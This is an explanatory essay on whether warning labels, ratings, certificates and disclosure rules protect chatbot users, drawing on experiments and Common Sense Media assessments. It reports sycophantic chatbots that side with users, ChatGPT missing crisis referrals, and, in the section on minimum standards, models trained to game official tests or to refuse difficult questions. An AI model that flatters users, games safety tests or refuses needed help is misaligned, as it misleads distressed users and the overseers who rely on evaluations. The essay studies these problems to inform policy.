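*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. As in the earlier experiments on flattery, the researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. They randomly assigned people to four groups that differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group saw no banner, and the second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw that warning and a statement that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

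The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
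| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant but small. A drop of 0.18 means that a person who saw the warning would give a lower trust rating than a person who saw no banner about 55% of the time. The effects in the last two rows are not significant. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

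The two effects differ less than the title suggests. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by 0.09. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having, and their margins of error for feeling in the right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a useful but modest benefit remains possible. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20 would be 0.3 points, well below the one-point gap that Cheng and colleagues found between flattering and disapproving chatbots.

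The measure closest to choice, how likely people were to use the chatbot again, fell slightly. The warning could steer people towards safer products if it appeared only on flattering chatbots, but the same banner on every chatbot wouldn't help users choose between them. Everyone in the experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have put people off a good one.

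Researchers in Germany tested a vaguer disclaimer in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

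The estimated drops in trustworthiness and credibility were roughly 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations, about the same size as several significant effects in the flattery experiment. That experiment had about 650 people in each group, compared with about 250 here, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Many participants also missed or forgot the disclaimer. More than half failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's data, though excluding them did not produce a significant effect.

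The sunscreen information was correct, so anyone who trusted it less because of the disclaimer would have been wrong to do so. A useful warning lowers trust in bad answers more than in good ones. A general reminder that chatbots make mistakes can do that only if it prompts people to check the answers.

### Seals and certificates

A certificate might help more than a warning because it can distinguish one product from another. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through a robo-adviser, a program that manages customers' money. Some read nothing about the program's quality. Others read either that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

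The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust or on how much people said they would invest. The median investment was 30% higher with the proven adviser, but Tausch and colleagues present this only as a descriptive difference, and the money was imaginary. The proof should have been the most reassuring because it can cover every possible customer, while ordinary testing covers only the cases that someone tries. It could guarantee, for example, that people who say they dislike risk always get a low-risk portfolio. Chatbots can't easily have such proofs, because nobody knows how to write "gives safe advice about chest pain" as a formula.

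Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. One result is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, since a good adviser can lose money in a bad year. Yet one lucky or unlucky outcome apparently affected people's trust more than a guarantee that covered every customer.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one in which labels increased trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they did not, possibly because labels work best for systems that people find moderately trustworthy and do little for those they already trust or distrust strongly. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) tested the effect of wording by giving 478 people guidelines for AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology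 seem easier to use and more benevolent but did not significantly change how people judged specific situations.

Scores that compare products may influence choices much more. In Klesel and Messer's experiment, almost everyone who saw only the star ratings followed them, although the ratings were fictional. The benefit of a rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is accurate.

### How a rating is made

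Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues made an early proposal for rating chatbots in *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings* (2020). They wanted a neutral party to test each chatbot for bias, abusive language, leaks of private information and needlessly complex language, then weight the results by each user's priorities. Each test gives a risk level of Low, Medium or High. The result for the user's top concern adds three points to its risk level, the second adds two, the third adds one and the last adds none. The level with the most points becomes the overall rating, and ties go to the higher risk.

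They tried this on existing collections of conversations. One set, about restaurant bookings, scored Low for bias and abuse, Medium for complexity and High for leaks. Its overall rating was Low for users who cared most about fairness, Medium for those who wanted simple language and High for those who cared most about privacy. A survey of 51 people broadly supported the assumed priorities.

The method has a serious weakness for sensitive tasks because it ignores a High risk on the concern a user ranks last. Someone who doesn't think about privacy could get a reassuring rating for a chatbot that leaks medical details. Users' priorities also differ from their vulnerabilities. A kidney patient may care about accuracy as much as anyone else and still need a different rating. Srivastava and colleagues also assumed that chatbots would stay the same after release, which was reasonable for many company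 chatbots in 2020 but is wrong for ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films and apps for parents, now runs a large rating programme for AI. It launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*). Testers set up teenage accounts when possible, play characters ranging from curious to vulnerable, and often repeat a prompt to see how much the answers vary. They rate the product on eight principles, including safety, effectiveness and use of data (Common Sense Media, *How we conduct AI risk assessments*).

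The overall rating, from Minimal to Unacceptable, depends on how bad each harm would be and how often it is likely to happen, rather than on an average. A severe harm gets the worst rating even if it is infrequent, while a negligible one rates Low even if testers expect it to happen. The institute also has "Red Lines" for dangers such as suicide, disordered eating and delusions, and currently expects products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The final rating still involves judgement. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says it alone controls the results.

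### Task, version, date and retest

A one-word risk rating can leave out a lot, as Claude's ratings show. Common Sense Media rated Claude's risk "minimal" in August 2024, in *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement* (2024). Its next full assessment, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), came 19 months later and rated Claude Moderate. Claude had gained web search and new models by then, and the testers' methods may have changed too, so the two ratings don't show that Claude became more dangerous.

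The 2026 assessment gives readers the details they need to judge whether it still applies. Testing ended on 25 February, and the models available were Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. By September, people were using Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which the rating doesn't cover.

Whether a chatbot is safe also depends on what it is used for. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated chatbots Unacceptable for supporting teenagers' mental health, and Claude was among those tested. The later report on Claude repeats the advice against this use, but a parent who saw only its "Moderate" rating would miss that advice. Both reports are about teenagers, so adults would need separate ratings.

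The institute handled updates better when it tested ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The testers ran their prompts in July and early August, then ran the same ones on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product Unacceptable in October. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary, and some protections had got worse. Repeating the prompts makes the comparison much fairer, although it can't separate the effects of the teen features from those of anything else OpenAI changed in those weeks.

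*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations, so the testers suspected that ChatGPT was responding to the accumulated history. OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that linking accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing had happened too early. Either explanation would produce the same pattern. Repeating the test a few days after linking, on accounts with no history, would help show which is right.

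OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is less convincing. It said its own data showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18, but that could be true even if the testers still found many referrals missing. For example, if ChatGPT had gone from making 60% of the necessary referrals to 73%, it would still miss more than one in four.

In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, who runs the institute's AI assessments, writes that a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed before anyone reads the result. Torney adds that automated tests through an API are faster but can miss the filters, memory and parental controls in the actual product. A practical compromise would be to run a small automated test through the chat window every week and repeat the full assessment when the results change.

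### What companies would have to disclose

Testers would also know when to repeat a test if companies told them about changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the model's documentation |
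| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, safety filter or routing | Log and disclose it within a set time |

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how these triggers could work. The drift trigger might have detected the flattery, but only if some of the fixed prompts invited it. The component trigger would have required OpenAI to disclose its emergency change to the system prompt, whether or not anyone noticed a difference.

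Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They expect companies to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility, and they warn that a company could keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts steady while its other behavior changed. Changing the prompts regularly, or keeping some secret, would make this harder. Disclosure could also include proof of which version is running. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already gives each deployment a code calculated from its contents, so testers can check that a deployment is identical to the one they evaluated.

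European law requires some disclosure, but little of it is meant for chatbot users. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to regulators. None of these articles requires companies to show users a chatbot's version or safety scores, or to notify them when the model changes.

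Telling people that they are talking to an AI protects them from deception, which is worthwhile in itself. But in the flattery experiment, the banner that said little more than this had no detectable effect, probably because the participants already knew they were talking to an AI.

### Informing users or setting a minimum

The best argument for informing users is that their needs differ. A nurse may want a direct answer about a maximum dose, while a frightened teenager may need the same chatbot to slow down and ask questions. A regulator who sets one rule for both will probably make the chatbot worse for one of them. Ratings can also help people who never read them. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies fix problems to improve their public ratings, according to KRDO. That requires only some customers, journalists or schools to pay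 attention.

The main drawback of labels, ratings and disclosure is that they leave users to judge safety for themselves, and people in distress are poorly placed to do that. Many people in the sunscreen experiment couldn't recall what they had been told about the chatbot's data. Information can also reassure people too much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* raises the concern that warnings offer a false sense of protection, and Common Sense Media has the same concern about parents who rely on ChatGPT's teen features.

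A minimum standard protects even people who don't notice labels or warnings, as routing distressed users to a better model was meant to do. It also addresses the cause of the harm. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to ask about the other person's side of a dispute before offering an opinion, which would help every user.

The main drawback of a minimum safety standard is that regulators have to define safety and measure it well. A company could meet a crude standard by training its model to pass the official test, or by having it refuse difficult questions, which would leave people without help they needed. Even if no company games the test, it has to be large to give reliable results. For example, a chatbot that detects 95% of crisis disclosures would score below 95% about 38% of the time on a test of 100 disclosures.

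Whether ratings or regulation would protect users better depends on how many people switch chatbots and how much regulation reduces the real rate of unsafe answers. As a rough illustration, suppose two equally popular chatbots give unsafe answers to 10% and 20% of sensitive questions, for an average of 15%. If a rating is published, 45% of the riskier chatbot's users notice it, and half of those switch, the average falls to 13.9%. If regulators instead make the riskier company reduce its rate to 12%, the average falls to 11% without anyone having to switch. But if the company mainly learns to pass the test and its real rate falls only to 18%, the average is 14%, slightly worse than with the rating.

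The case for a minimum standard is therefore strongest where failure is severe and experts largely agree on the right response, as when someone describes crushing chest pain or a plan for suicide. Users shouldn't have to compare products to get an adequate answer in these cases. Where people reasonably want different amounts of caution, a rule would take away a choice that a good rating could help them make.
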